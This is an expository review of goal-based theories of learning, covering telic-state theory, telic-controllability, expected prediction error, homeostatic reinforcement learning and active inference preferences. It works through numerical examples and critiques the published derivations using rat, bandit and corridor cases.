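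Amir and colleagues report that the rule yields probability matching, which researchers often find when people choose repeatedly between two options. If the left lever wins on 70 per cent of presses and the right lever on 30 per cent, a person who matches probabilities would press left 70 per cent of the time. They would average 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 wins per press, compared with 0.7 for always pressing left.

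The worked example doesn't support this. The formula behind the claim sets the probability of pressing left equal to the share of left presses in the projected distribution, so the agent matches that distribution rather than the levers' payoff rates. With the target of 0.6 wins per press, the probability is 0.54 after one projection and approaches 0.75 with repetition. The end point depends on the target. It is 0.70 if the target happens to be 0.58, and with a target of 0.7 the agent gradually approaches always pressing left. After ten projections towards the target of 0.6, the agent presses left about 70 per cent of the time, so an experimenter who stopped watching then would see what looks like probability matching, even though the probability is still rising towards 0.75.

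Amir and colleagues changed the agent's goal in this example from winning as often as possible in 2023 to reaching a specific number of wins in 2024. Probability matching is puzzling because it wins less often than always choosing the better option, so an agent that wants as many wins as possible has no reason to match under either theory. To account for matching, telic-state theory would need to explain why people aim for the win rate that matching produces.

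### Reward maximisation as one goal among many

Reinforcement learning is a special case of the theory. The goal is then a ranking of experience distributions by expected total reward, discounted or not, and each telic state contains all the distributions with the same expected total. Amir and colleagues therefore describe their theory as extending reinforcement learning rather than contradicting it.

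In practice, though, a reinforcement learner can try to increase its reward without knowing how much is available, while the telic rule needs a particular telic state as its target. Setting the target too high does no harm in the bandit. If the target is 0.8 wins per press, which no policy can reach, the agent ends up always pressing left, and the telic distance never falls below 0.026 nats. But the preference ordering alone only ranks more wins above fewer. Something else has to set the target, which is part of the problem of goal selection.

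### Goals about patterns of events

The theory has more to offer when an agent cares about how events fit together. People who are absorbed in music, sport, games or meditation often report a state of flow, which psychologists describe in terms of a match between a person's skill and the challenge. To describe what such people want, Amir and colleagues propose goals about transitions. These score an experience by counting pairs of neighbouring events:

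score = Σ α(o,a) × (times action a follows observation o) + Σ β(a,o) × (times observation o follows action a)

The weights α and β express how much the agent values each pair. For instance, a juggler might give a catch a high weight after a difficult throw and a low one after an easy throw.

This particular formula only accumulates local rewards, although Amir and colleagues present such goals as going beyond that. It adds up one amount per event, and an ordinary reward can supply each amount as long as the state includes the previous event, as it could for the agent that had to repeat its last lever press.

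They then argue that, in a fixed environment, maximising this score means minimising the cross entropy between the agent's policy and a reference policy defined by the α weights. They conclude that such a goal penalises complex policies without needing a separate penalty term. But minimising cross entropy does not make the agent imitate the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy chooses the first of two actions 80 per cent of the time. Copying it gives a cross entropy of 0.50 nats, while always choosing the first action gives only 0.22. The goal therefore favours the most rigid behaviour, whereas a penalty for departing from the reference, such as the KL divergence, would favour copying it.

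The derivation also relies on an approximation that leaves out how often the first event in each pair occurs. Suppose an agent in the bandit assigns one point to each win that follows a left press and none to other wins. It earns 0.35 points per press if it presses left half the time and 0.7 if it always does. The approximation gives 0.35 in both cases, because the environment fixes the chance that a left press wins. As a result, the β weights do not affect which policy is chosen, even though they describe how much the agent values the results of its actions, which is what matters most for flow. Including the frequencies would fix this.

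A better case for the theory is a person who wants the outcome to depend on what they do. If they always press the left lever and win, or always press the right lever and lose, the outcome never varies, so their choice makes no visible difference. If they press each lever half the time, the outcome varies and depends entirely on which lever they press. Like the rat that wanted balanced average amounts of food and water, they prefer an even mixture to either lever alone, so a preference ordering over distributions can express the goal but no reward can. This goal is arguably closer to what a musician or basketball player enjoys than any count of transitions.

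### What the ordering must satisfy

Telic-state theory drops three of the five axioms that Bowling and colleagues require for a Markov reward (independence, continuity and temporal γ-indifference), but it still needs completeness and transitivity. If a rat cannot compare more food with less danger, one can put the two options in separate telic states, but moving from one to the other is then neither progress nor a setback. The objection that some values cannot be compared therefore applies to this theory as it does to rewards.

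In a noisy world, two policies will almost never have exactly the same chance of success, so strict equality would give nearly every policy its own telic state. Amir and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore differences up to a tolerance ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and three policies reach the pellet with probabilities of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66. The first then counts as equal to the second, and the second to the third, but the first and third differ by 0.16 and are not equal. Because this kind of equality is not transitive, it does not sort policies into separate classes, which the definition of a telic state requires. Fixed bands, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7, would solve the problem, but the agent would then distinguish 0.59 from 0.61 while treating 0.51 and 0.59 as the same. Amir and colleagues use fixed thresholds of this sort in an example about navigation.

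People's choices are not always transitive either. Someone may choose A over B, B over C and C over A, as the psychologist Amos Tversky reported in 1969. Amir and colleagues reply that the underlying preferences can still be transitive, because people have to judge options by sampling from experience distributions, and random variation in the samples can make their choices inconsistent. They refer readers to a supplement for details, but it contains no worked case.

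It is possible to construct one, and it shows that sampling can do more than add noise. Suppose an animal visits three feeding sites, each of which gives one of three numbers of pellets with equal probability:

- Site A gives 2, 4 or 9.
- Site B gives 1, 6 or 8.
- Site C gives 3, 5 or 7.

All three sites average five pellets, so a goal that ranks sites by their average puts them in the same telic state. If the animal remembers one visit to each site and picks whichever gave more, its choices will still form a circle, because it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each five times in nine.

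Experimenters could test this explanation. If the animal scores its samples on a single scale and draws them independently, it cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A each more than about 62 per cent of the time. If an animal showed each of these preferences in nine choices out of ten, its behaviour would need another explanation, such as that it compares different features of the options in each pair.

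### Estimating the current telic state

The learning rule lets the policy depend on the agent's entire history, which is a lot for an animal to remember. Amir and colleagues suggest that the agent could instead track only the telic state it is probably in and base its actions on that. To estimate this state, the agent finds the experience distribution that makes its history so far most probable and takes the telic state to which that distribution belongs.

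Without further restrictions, the answer is always trivial, because the distribution that makes a history most probable is the one in which that history is certain. Suppose the agent in the bandit has pressed left on six of ten presses and won on seven. The estimate puts it in the telic state for 0.7 wins per press. With the real levers, six left presses in ten earn only 0.54 wins per press on average, and the extra wins came from luck, not the policy. The agent could avoid this error by considering only distributions that some policy can produce in its environment, which would give 0.54. The published formula does not include this restriction.

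A different difficulty arises in the maze if the goal ranks distributions by the probability of having reached the pellet. The rat has not reached it at either the start or the junction, so the estimate puts the rat in the same telic state at both places. If the policy depends only on the telic state, the rat must choose its actions with the same probabilities at both, although it needs to run forward at the start and turn left at the junction. Letting the policy also use the current observation would fix this, but the telic states would then no longer be the whole state representation.

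Amir and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut discards information, need not produce Markov states and may not be optimal. They also distinguish their approach from theories in which an animal infers hidden causes in its environment and more evidence reduces its uncertainty about them. The agent constructs telic states itself, and further observations need not make it more certain which one it is in.

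### What the theory takes as given

The agent in the theory already has a model of its environment. Amir and colleagues say they leave aside how it acquires or updates this model, and that an imperfect model gives only approximate telic states. In the bandit, the agent could do without a model by counting how many of its wins and losses came from each lever, because the projection depends only on those counts. A rat entering a new maze has no such counts and has to find out where the arms lead, a part of learning that the theory does not yet describe.

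The agent also starts with a list of possible observations and actions. Amir and colleagues accept that this shifts the burden of explanation from states to the representations involved in sensing and moving. They reply that goals shape those representations too, citing experiments on motivated perception, in which what people want influences what they see, and studies in which the brain's representation of an action depends on the task. They add that evolution has arguably tuned nervous systems to detect what matters to an animal's goals. A hierarchy of goals at different timescales might then produce a hierarchy of representations, with slow evolutionary goals determining what an animal can sense and faster ones determining how it groups what it senses.

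The experiments make it plausible that goals influence perception, but the theory requires more than influence. If a goal is a ranking of sequences of observations, the observations must exist before the goal can rank them. A hierarchy passes this problem from one level to the next until it reaches evolution, which can select for useful senses without having preferences. It is reasonable to stop there, and defenders of reward stop at the same place when they say that evolution built in the reward function.

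## Choosing goals that a limited agent can reach

Telic-state theory derives an agent's states and learning rule from a goal, so it must also explain how the agent acquires that goal. The agent cannot simply choose the most valuable goal, because goals and values depend on each other, so it needs another standard for choosing.

### The regress

Some researchers find such a standard in meta-reasoning, in which an agent weighs what it would gain from a goal against the computation needed to pursue it. A rat might settle for a nearby crumb because working out the route to a pellet takes too much effort. Amir and colleagues object that meta-reasoning does not explain why the agent measures gains in one way and not another, or why it weighs them only against computation and not against energy, emotional strain or social harm. Saying that the agent prefers to weigh things this way introduces a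 preference about preferences, which needs its own explanation, and so on without end.

Their solution is to judge a goal by the telic states it creates. They argue that certain properties of a set of telic states are desirable whatever the goal, so an agent can use these properties to choose between goals without needing a further preference to justify them. The property they develop is that the agent can reach all of its telic states through limited changes in behaviour.

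In the opening of a chess game, for example, a player who can plan only a few moves ahead gets little guidance from the goal of checkmate, because nearly every sensible move seems to leave the chance of winning unchanged. The goal of developing the pieces and controlling the centre separates good moves from bad ones straight away. Very coarse goals have the same drawback as checkmate. Abel and Ho note that if a goal only divides policies into good and bad, an agent with a bad policy cannot tell from its class whether it is getting closer to a good one.

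The goal in the chess example is useful as well as reachable. Players aim for the centre because experience has taught them that it helps them win. Getting every pawn onto a light square is equally practical in the opening, since it takes four moves, but it does not help win the game.

### Telic-controllability

A set of telic states is telic-controllable if the agent can get from its usual policy to every one of them in a finite number of policy changes, none of them too large. The size of a change is the KL divergence of the new experience distribution from the old one, so each change must satisfy

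D(P_new‖P_old) ≤ δ

Whether a goal passes this test depends on three things besides the environment:

- The default policy is where the agent starts. A goal that is out of reach for a novice may be within reach for an expert, whose usual behaviour is already closer to it.
- The capacity δ limits how much the agent can change its behaviour at once.
- The sensitivity ε is the smallest difference in the chance of success that the agent takes into account. With a smaller ε, a slight chance of success already counts as progress, so the agent has less far to go, but it has to keep track of finer distinctions.

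*Learning telic-controllable state representations* describes the result as a tradeoff. Coarse telic states are simple to represent but may require large changes in policy, while finer ones are generally easier to reach. An agent therefore benefits from ignoring some detail, which the paper calls "deliberate ignorance", as long as it can still reach its next improvement.

The paper also gives an algorithm that repairs a goal which fails the test:

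1. Find all the telic states that the agent can reach from its default policy.
2. For each unreachable state, find the distribution in it that is closest to what the default policy produces.
3. Mix that distribution with the default one, giving it as much weight as the capacity allows.
4. Create a new telic state from everything within ε of the mixture, and rank it between the default state and the unreachable one.
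5. Repeat until the agent can reach every telic state.

The algorithm's output is a new goal, because adding a telic state changes the preference ordering.

### A rat in a corridor

The paper demonstrates the algorithm on an agent moving along a line, which it likens to a rodent in a narrow corridor with food in one stretch and an unpleasant puff of air in another. The reported results do not follow from the set-up as printed, so the version below is a reconstruction that produces the same pattern.

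A rat takes 30 steps along the corridor. The length of each step is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation (or spread) σ, and positive steps go right. By default μ is 0 and σ is 1, so the rat wanders without getting anywhere in particular. It succeeds if its average step falls in a target range, and a policy belongs to the desired telic state if it gives at least a 0.1 chance of success. The capacity is 1 nat per step. Changing the policy from (μ₀, σ₀) to (μ, σ) costs

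ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²] / (2σ₀²) − ½

nats per step. If the spread stays at 1, this is half the square of the change in the mean.

Suppose the target range is 1.5 to 2.5. The average of 30 steps has a spread of 1/√30, or about 0.18, so a mean of about 1.27 is enough for a 0.1 chance of landing in the range. Changing to that mean requires 0.80 nats, which is within the rat's capacity. If the experimenter then moves the target range to 2 to 3, the rat needs a mean of about 1.77, which requires 1.56 nats. Changing the spread as well hardly helps, since the combination that requires the fewest nats (a mean of 1.71 and a spread of 1.22) still requires about 1.5.

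An intermediate policy solves the problem:

| Change in mean step | What it achieves | Cost (nats per step) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.27 | Reaches the original target | 0.80 |
| 0 to 1.77 | Reaches the moved target in one change | 1.56 |
| 0 to 1.41 | Reaches the intermediate policy | 1.00 |
| 1.41 to 1.77 | Reaches the moved target from there | 0.06 |

The last change takes few nats because the number required grows with the square of the distance. For the same reason, the two smaller changes total only 1.06 nats, and ten equal changes from 0 to 1.77 would total just 0.16 nats. The capacity therefore limits how fast the rat can change its policy but not how far it can eventually change it.

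In the set-up as printed, success depends on the rat's final position, not its average step. The paper's intermediate policy, with a mean of 1.37 and a spread of 1.15, would carry the rat about 41 units along the corridor, but the centre of the moved target is only 2.5 units from the start. The rat also wouldn't need an intermediate state to reach the moved target. Under a policy with a mean of 0.1 and a spread of 0.6, it finishes in the food region on about 24 per cent of runs and in the air-puff region on about 8 per cent. That difference exceeds the required margin of 0.1, and achieving it takes only about 0.2 nats.

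The units are also inconsistent. The paper sets the capacity at 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, but under the formula in its first version the intermediate policy requires 0.96 nats, more than the capacity allows. These discrepancies undermine the illustration but do not affect the definition of telic-controllability.

### Whether the rat needs an intermediate state

The definition allows any finite number of changes, which need not each reach a new telic state, so the rat in the reconstruction could move to a mean of 1.41 and then to 1.77 while keeping its original goal. Its telic states were therefore already controllable under the definition. The theory's learning rule could also take the rat there, because the telic distance to the target keeps shrinking even while the rat stays in the same telic state.

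The published example avoids this because it involves only a single change of policy. The algorithm avoids it by continuing its search from a new policy only if that policy reaches a new telic state. Without some such restriction on the criterion, a chain of small enough changes leads to almost any telic state that a policy can produce, however low the capacity.

One reason for the restriction is that an animal may give up on a change that brings no noticeable improvement. With its default policy, the rat would reach the moved target about three times in 10²⁸ runs. With an intermediate policy whose mean is 1.41, it would succeed about once in 1,500 runs, which is much better but still far below the 0.1 it can detect. If the rat valued the intermediate policy for its own sake, it would have a reason to keep it until the last change brought the food within reach.

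That value cannot come from the original goal, because under that goal a chance of one in 1,500 counts the same as no chance. Step 4 of the algorithm does not supply it either, because the default policy's chance of success is within ε of the intermediate policy's, so both would end up in the new telic state. The published example avoids this problem by marking out a new region of the corridor, in which the rat previously had no interest, and having the rat prefer policies that are likely to end there.

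Even when the agent notices the improvement, the new telic state can contain two policies that do not count as equal to each other, because "equal within ε" is not transitive. Fixing the thresholds in advance avoids this problem.

The algorithm also needs a description of successful behaviour before the agent can achieve it. In the corridor this is easy to calculate. In chess, the agent would have to find the pattern of winning games that is closest to how it plays now, which a beginner cannot do. The theory limits how quickly the agent can change its behaviour, but not how much it can work out beforehand.

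### Refining a goal and supplying one

An agent that is indifferent to everything has a single telic state, which contains every experience distribution. It is already in that state, so its representation is telic-controllable even with a capacity of zero. If controllability were the only standard for choosing goals, complete indifference would be at least as good as any other choice.

*Learning telic-controllable state representations* avoids this conclusion by suggesting only that limited agents should prefer controllable goals "all else being equal". But controllability then helps an agent choose only among goals it already has other reasons to consider, and the theory does not explain those reasons. It can explain why a rat that wants the moved food first aims for a point on the way, but not why the rat wants food.

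The escape from the regress requires controllability to be desirable for every conceivable goal, which is also doubtful. Under the definition, the agent must be able to reach every telic state, including the worst. A rat that wants to avoid the air puff is better off if no small change in its behaviour would lead there, but its telic states then do not count as controllable, and the algorithm would add an intermediate state on the way to the air puff. Amir and colleagues value controllability partly because it lets agents adapt when their goals shift, and a rat might one day have a reason to visit that end of the corridor. But someone who has just quit smoking has good reason to keep a relapse as far out of reach as possible.

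Taken literally, the definition also includes telic states that no policy can produce, such as every win rate above 0.7 in the earlier example with two levers. Limiting the definition to achievable states that are better than the current state would remove both problems, but the indifferent agent would still satisfy the definition.

### Choosing goals by expected surprise

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a different standard. A subjective function is an objective that an agent uses to choose its goals and that depends on the agent's own current condition. Gershman's main example is the expected prediction error, which adds up the reward prediction errors the agent can expect while pursuing a goal, with later ones counting for less. If the agent's estimates change slowly, this sum comes to

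expected prediction error = actual value of pursuing the goal − the agent's estimate of that value

Suppose a goal's actual value to a rat is 0.9, but the rat estimates it at only 0.3. The expected prediction error is 0.6. The error is zero for a goal the rat has already mastered, because its estimate matches the actual value, and for an impossible goal from which it expects nothing. A rat that chooses the goal with the largest expected error will therefore pursue goals it can achieve but does not yet expect to. It will move on once it has learned to achieve them, whereas an agent that only maximised value would keep returning to the easiest reward.

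An agent that sets its own rewards might also cheat by declaring everything rewarding. Gershman makes resistance to such self-deception one of five criteria for a good subjective function. The others are that the agent:

- covers a broad range of goals;
- expands that range efficiently, by choosing achievable goals and moving on from completed ones;
- reuses calculations that it already performs;
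- does not depend heavily on which features the modeller includes in its states.

Expected prediction error resists this form of cheating because an agent that comes to expect reward everywhere is no longer surprised by it. The agent could still keep its surprises large by learning slowly, so Gershman also considers a weighted combination of expected prediction error and ordinary value, which penalises slow learning.

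This standard explains better than controllability why an agent takes up new goals. An agent that is indifferent to everything satisfies controllability but has no prospect of a pleasant surprise. However, Gershman's goals are states that the agent tries to reach, so they presuppose the states that telic-state theory is meant to derive.

The regress also returns, since one can ask why an agent should seek surprise. Gershman points out that an animal that enjoyed being eaten or falling off a cliff would not survive long. Natural selection can therefore rule out some standards without the animal needing to prefer one over another. But this does not show that selection favoured expected prediction error in particular, and experiments on how people choose goals are a better test of that.

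Gershman concedes that a single reinforcement learner could do the same job if its states included the agent's internal condition. Separating the choice of a goal from its pursuit simplifies planning once the agent has chosen a goal, but the agent may then persist with a poor one. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (2026), by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, likewise proposes separate algorithms for selecting and pursuing goals.

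### Transformative experiences

The philosopher L. A. Paul uses the term "transformative experience" for an experience, such as becoming a parent, that changes both what a person knows and what they care about. These experiences are a problem for theories of rational choice because the person's preferences may differ before and after the experience. Gershman argues that having a baby differs from an ordinary choice between actions because it changes what the person finds rewarding.

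Amir and colleagues suggest that a person could choose such an experience for the properties of the telic states it would lead to. They think this may avoid the regress, because the person would not need to rank whole sets of preferences. The suggestion also fits reports that people see the world differently afterwards, since new goals bring new distinctions.

The suggestion faces two difficulties as a guide to the decision. First, to compare the telic states before and after having a child, a prospective parent would have to know what they will come to care about, and a transformative experience makes that hard to predict. Second, if controllability is the criterion, it can favour the wrong change. A drug that left someone wanting only to sit in a chair would give them telic states that are very easy to reach, but few people would see that as a reason to take it.

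## Other formal theories that put goals first

Homeostatic theories address why a rat wants food at all, a question that telic-state theory leaves open. Like several other theories in psychology, neuroscience and AI, they make goals central to learning, but they differ in how they define a goal and where they say it comes from.

### Reward as the reduction of a bodily need

Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow limits. In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals learn to do whatever reduces a bodily need. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combine this idea with reinforcement learning. Each bodily quantity has a present level h and a set point h*, which is the ideal level. The animal's drive measures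 how far it is from all its set points:

D = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where the sum runs over the quantities, and n and m are constants. An outcome's reward is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

reward = drive before − drive after

If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive from a single need is the squared distance from its set point. Suppose a rat's energy level has a set point of 100 and a meal adds 10. At level 80 the drive is 20² = 400, and the meal lowers it to 10² = 100, so the reward is 300. At level 95 the same meal takes the rat to 105, which is as far from the set point, so the reward is 0. At level 100 the reward is −100.

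In this theory, a goal is a set point supplied by evolution. The animal calculates the reward from its own bodily condition, which removes the reward paradox for needs such as hunger and thirst.

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that discounts the future will collect the most reward by keeping its drive as low as possible over time. If D₀ is the present drive and D₁, D₂ and so on are the later ones, then

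r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change D₀, so it can increase the total only by making the later drives smaller. Without discounting, the rewards over any period add up to the first drive minus the last. A rat that starved for a week and then ate its fill would therefore receive the same total reward as one that ate straight away. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount future rewards to stay healthy. This conclusion depends on how they define reward. If the animal instead received a penalty equal to its drive at every moment, it would have a reason to eat early even without discounting.

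### Animal findings the theory explains

Hull's theory had trouble explaining behaviour that moves the body away from its set point. In one experiment, animals were given a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The temperature drop was clear on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

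Keramati and Gutkin reproduce this in a simulation in which the animal can either start warming itself at the cue or do nothing. A simplified example shows why warming is better. Suppose ethanol lowers the temperature by two degrees and the response raises it by one degree beforehand. The squared deviations from normal temperature before and after the ethanol acts are 0 and 4 if the animal does nothing, and 1 and 1 if it warms itself, which is a smaller total. A theory that multiplies the learned value of an outcome by the animal's present need cannot explain the response so easily, because the animal is not yet cold when the cue appears.

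A second experiment separated the taste of water from its effect on the body. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for one group and directly to the stomach for the other. The first group started pecking the yellow key and later pecked more slowly as their thirst faded. The second group never started pecking it, even though the water would have relieved their thirst just as well.

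To explain this, Keramati and Gutkin assume that animals estimate the benefit of food or water from its taste and other sensations in the mouth. Water that bypasses the mouth has an estimated benefit of zero, so it isn't rewarding. It still hydrates the animal, which explains why, in related tests, animals stopped responding after the same total amount of water whether or not it passed through the mouth. The assumption also explains the appeal of saccharin, whose sweetness leads animals to expect calories it doesn't provide.

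This account is plausible, but it weakens the link between reward and health, since the proof holds only if the estimates are right on average. For very tasty foods, Keramati and Gutkin also add a bonus T that does not depend on need. In the example above, a rat at its set point would keep eating if T were more than 100. The bonus fits findings on overeating, but the set points do not explain this reward.

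The shape of the drive function accounts for four more general patterns. With the numbers used above:

- Larger meals are more rewarding, up to the set point. At level 80, a meal of 5 earns 175 and a meal of 10 earns 300. Rats do work harder for larger rewards.
- Hungrier animals find food more rewarding. At level 70, the meal of 10 earns 500.
- Other needs compete with hunger. If the rat at level 80 is also 30 units short of water, the meal earns only about 79. In real animals, hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, for example.
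- Animals avoid risk. At level 80, a certain meal of 10 earns 300, but an even chance of 20 or nothing earns 200 on average.

Keramati and Gutkin chose the range of n and m to obtain these patterns, so the patterns are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The 2014 paper also lists several predictions that could count against the theory if they failed. A meal large enough to overshoot the set point should be worth less than a smaller one, whereas a theory that multiplies meal size by need implies that a bigger meal is always worth more. An animal offered one outcome that helps its condition and one that harms it should take the helpful one first. If the food from each lever press suddenly drops from 1 gram to 0.125 grams, the animal should show a short burst of pressing to get back to its set point.

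Later work has extended the theory. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* adds an account of how the brain adjusts learned values to the body's condition, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses the theory to model eating over longer periods. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to how dopamine responses to salt depend on an animal's need for sodium.

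### Set points for careers and money

Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also learn set points for things such as financial security, social status and moral worth. In their example, a student choosing a career would have to compare a vast number of possible futures to maximise reward. They propose that she instead first adopts the goal of becoming a lawyer, then reduces her distance from it by applying to law school, studying for exams and going out less. They see a simpler version of this in honey bees, which are thought to store a view of their home and return by reducing the mismatch between that view and what is in front of them.

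They tested one consequence of the idea with a virtual zoo. On each trial, a participant chose between offers of different numbers of lions and elephants. Earnings depended on whichever animal the zoo had fewer of, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned two units. People's choices depended about equally on the size of the offers and on which animal was in shorter supply, as the theory predicts for someone trying to balance two needs. However, because the payment rule rewarded balance, someone who only wanted money would also have kept count of both animals. The task therefore shows that people can balance two quantities, but not that they do so by nature.

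Risk is a harder test for the theory. Juechems and Summerfield argue that it can explain the finding that birds take more risks at dusk when they need enough energy to survive a cold night. But if drive grows with the square of the distance, the theory predicts the opposite. Suppose a bird is 20 units short and can choose between a certain 10 units and an even chance of 20 or nothing. The certain option earns more reward, as in the rat's case, but the bird would die overnight, whereas the gamble gives it a one-in-two chance of surviving. The theory predicts risk-taking if drive grows with the square root of the distance, since the certain option then earns 1.3 and the gamble 2.2. But the same animal would need one drive function during the day and another at dusk. A telic-state goal that ranks distributions by the probability of surviving the night would favour the gamble without this adjustment.

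Set points also seem a poor way to describe wanting as much of something as possible. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that getting richer does not always reduce the desire for wealth, although they cite evidence that taxi drivers tend to stop work after earning a fixed amount, even on busy days. They also accept that pleasure alone drives some behaviour, such as taking an extra bite of dessert when full.

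They suggest that people learn more complex goals as means of meeting simple needs, and learn others from friends and advertising. They admit that they do not know how people set their goals, and they think the process is partly arbitrary.

### Active inference and preferred outcomes

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes perception and action as ways of reducing the mismatch between an agent's model of the world and what it observes. The agent's goal is a preferred distribution, which assigns high probabilities to the outcomes it wants. In *The anatomy of choice* (2013), Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues propose that an agent acts to minimise the KL divergence between the states it desires and the states it can attain.

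This part of the theory resembles telic distance, but active inference usually puts the agent's predicted distribution Q first and the preferred distribution P* second:

risk = D(Q‖P*)

Suppose a rat's preferred distribution gives food a probability of 0.9 and no food a probability of 0.1. A policy that yields food with probability 0.8 has a risk of 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.044 nats. A policy that guarantees food has a risk of ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats. On this term alone, the policy that guarantees food scores worse than the one that yields it with probability 0.8.

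The risk is the difference between two quantities. The first is the average surprise of the outcomes, judged by the preferred distribution, and it is lowest when food is certain. The second is the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how varied they are, which the formula subtracts:

| Probability of food | Average surprise (nats) | Entropy (nats) | Risk (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
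| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

When food is certain, the rat's outcomes have no variety to reduce the risk. The preferred distribution in effect describes how often the rat wants food, so getting food too often is also a mismatch. If the rat wants food every time, its preferred probability of food should be close to 1. At 0.99, certain food has a risk of 0.01 nats and an 80 per cent chance of food has a risk of 0.43 nats, so certain food is preferred, as expected.

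Ranking policies by risk also creates a preference that no reward can express. A rat that follows the 80 per cent policy on half its days and the certain policy on the other half gets food 90 per cent of the time. This mixture has zero risk, so it ranks above either policy alone, which violates the independence axiom.

The order of the two distributions matters most when one of them gives an outcome zero probability. Telic distance is infinite if the policy can never produce what the target requires. Risk is infinite if the policy might produce an outcome that has zero probability under the preferred distribution. Active inference can therefore express an absolute prohibition on an outcome, such as meeting the cat, by giving it a preferred probability of zero.

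Risk is only one part of what the agent minimises, which the theory calls expected free energy:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity − novelty

Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent's observations would be even if it knew its true situation. A rat trying to reduce ambiguity will favour a lit corridor, where it can see clearly, over a dark one. Novelty is how much the agent expects to learn about how the world works, for example by entering an arm it has never visited. These terms can reverse the ranking in the food example. The gap in risk there is only 0.061 nats, so the policy with certain food would have the lower expected free energy if it offered 0.07 nats more novelty than the other.

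### How the form of a preference affects learning

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, point out that researchers have given little attention to how to specify the preferred distribution. They compared four ways of doing so, using simulated agents on a grid of nine tiles. Each agent had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right without knowing in advance where its moves would take it. Six of the 256 possible sequences of four moves reach the goal.

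An agent with a hard goal put nearly all its preference on one tile, while an agent with a soft goal also gave some preference to nearby tiles. Half of the agents had only the final goal. The others also had an intermediate goal for every step, which the paper calls goal shaping. Each kind had ten agents, and each agent made 200 attempts.

The agents with hard intermediate goals did best, and all ten reached the final tile on every attempt from the eighth onwards. Those with soft intermediate goals took longer and still failed occasionally. Among agents without intermediate goals, success dropped sharply around the fiftieth attempt and then recovered, with at least six in ten succeeding on most later attempts. Soft goals worked slightly better than hard ones for these agents. They also learned more about the grid and eventually found all six routes, whereas the agents with hard intermediate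 goals kept to a single route.

The agents without intermediate goals sometimes gave low risk scores to sequences that fail. Torresan and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliarity. An agent that doesn't know where a sequence leads spreads its prediction over many tiles, and that prediction is closer to the preferred distribution than a confident prediction of the wrong tile.

This can make a failing sequence look better than a successful one. Suppose, for example, that the preferred distribution gives the goal tile 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. Predicting the goal tile with certainty has a risk of 0.08 nats, predicting a wrong tile with certainty has a risk of 4.61, and spreading the prediction evenly over all nine has a risk of 1.91. A familiar, correct route passes through three other tiles before reaching the goal, so its total risk is 3 × 4.61 + 0.08 = 13.9 nats. A completely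 unfamiliar sequence has a lower total risk, 4 × 1.91 = 7.6. With an intermediate goal at each step, the correct route's total risk would be about 0.3, well below that of the unfamiliar sequence.

This quirk encourages exploration, because an agent drawn to an unfamiliar sequence finds out where it leads. But it also means the risk term measures more than how well a policy serves the goal.

In these simulations, the researchers supply the preferences. Torresan and colleagues say that active inference agents generally cannot learn what they should want, and that specifying a preferred distribution amounts to designing a reward function. They also cite a proof that minimising expected free energy maximises reward in certain settings, if researchers build the preferred distribution from the rewards. Active inference therefore explains the origin of goals no better than reinforcement learning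 does.

Homeostasis can fill part of this gap. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that natural selection has restricted each species to a range of bodily conditions, and that an animal's drive measures how improbable its present condition is within that range. An outcome that lowers the drive then also makes the animal's condition less surprising, so for bodily needs a set point and a preferred distribution describe the same goal.

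### Agents that receive or choose their goals

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Kaelbling helped to establish in the early 1990s, the agent receives both a goal and its present state as inputs. A rat modelled this way stores one value for turning left at the junction when the goal is the pellet and another for when the goal is water. When the rat becomes thirsty, its goal input changes from the pellet to water, and it uses values it has already learned.

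Formally, this is similar to splitting the junction into "junction, hungry" and "junction, thirsty". The advantage is that an agent can learn about several goals from a single run. A rat that looks for the pellet but ends up at the water has still learned something about how to get to the water.

Cédric Colas and colleagues use the term "autotelic" in the survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) for agents that generate both their own goals and their own learning signals. The term comes from the Greek words for "self" and "end". An agent that pursues only goals given to it from outside is not autotelic, however flexible it is. Each goal comes with a goal-achievement function, which measures progress towards the goal and so provides the reward.

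Teodorescu and Oudeyer (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, describe how an autotelic agent can make its own curriculum, starting with easy goals and moving on to harder ones until it has mastered every skill within its reach. They recommend expressing the goals in language because words can be abstract and combine in many ways. An agent that understands "open the box" and "find the key" could then set itself a new goal that involves both.

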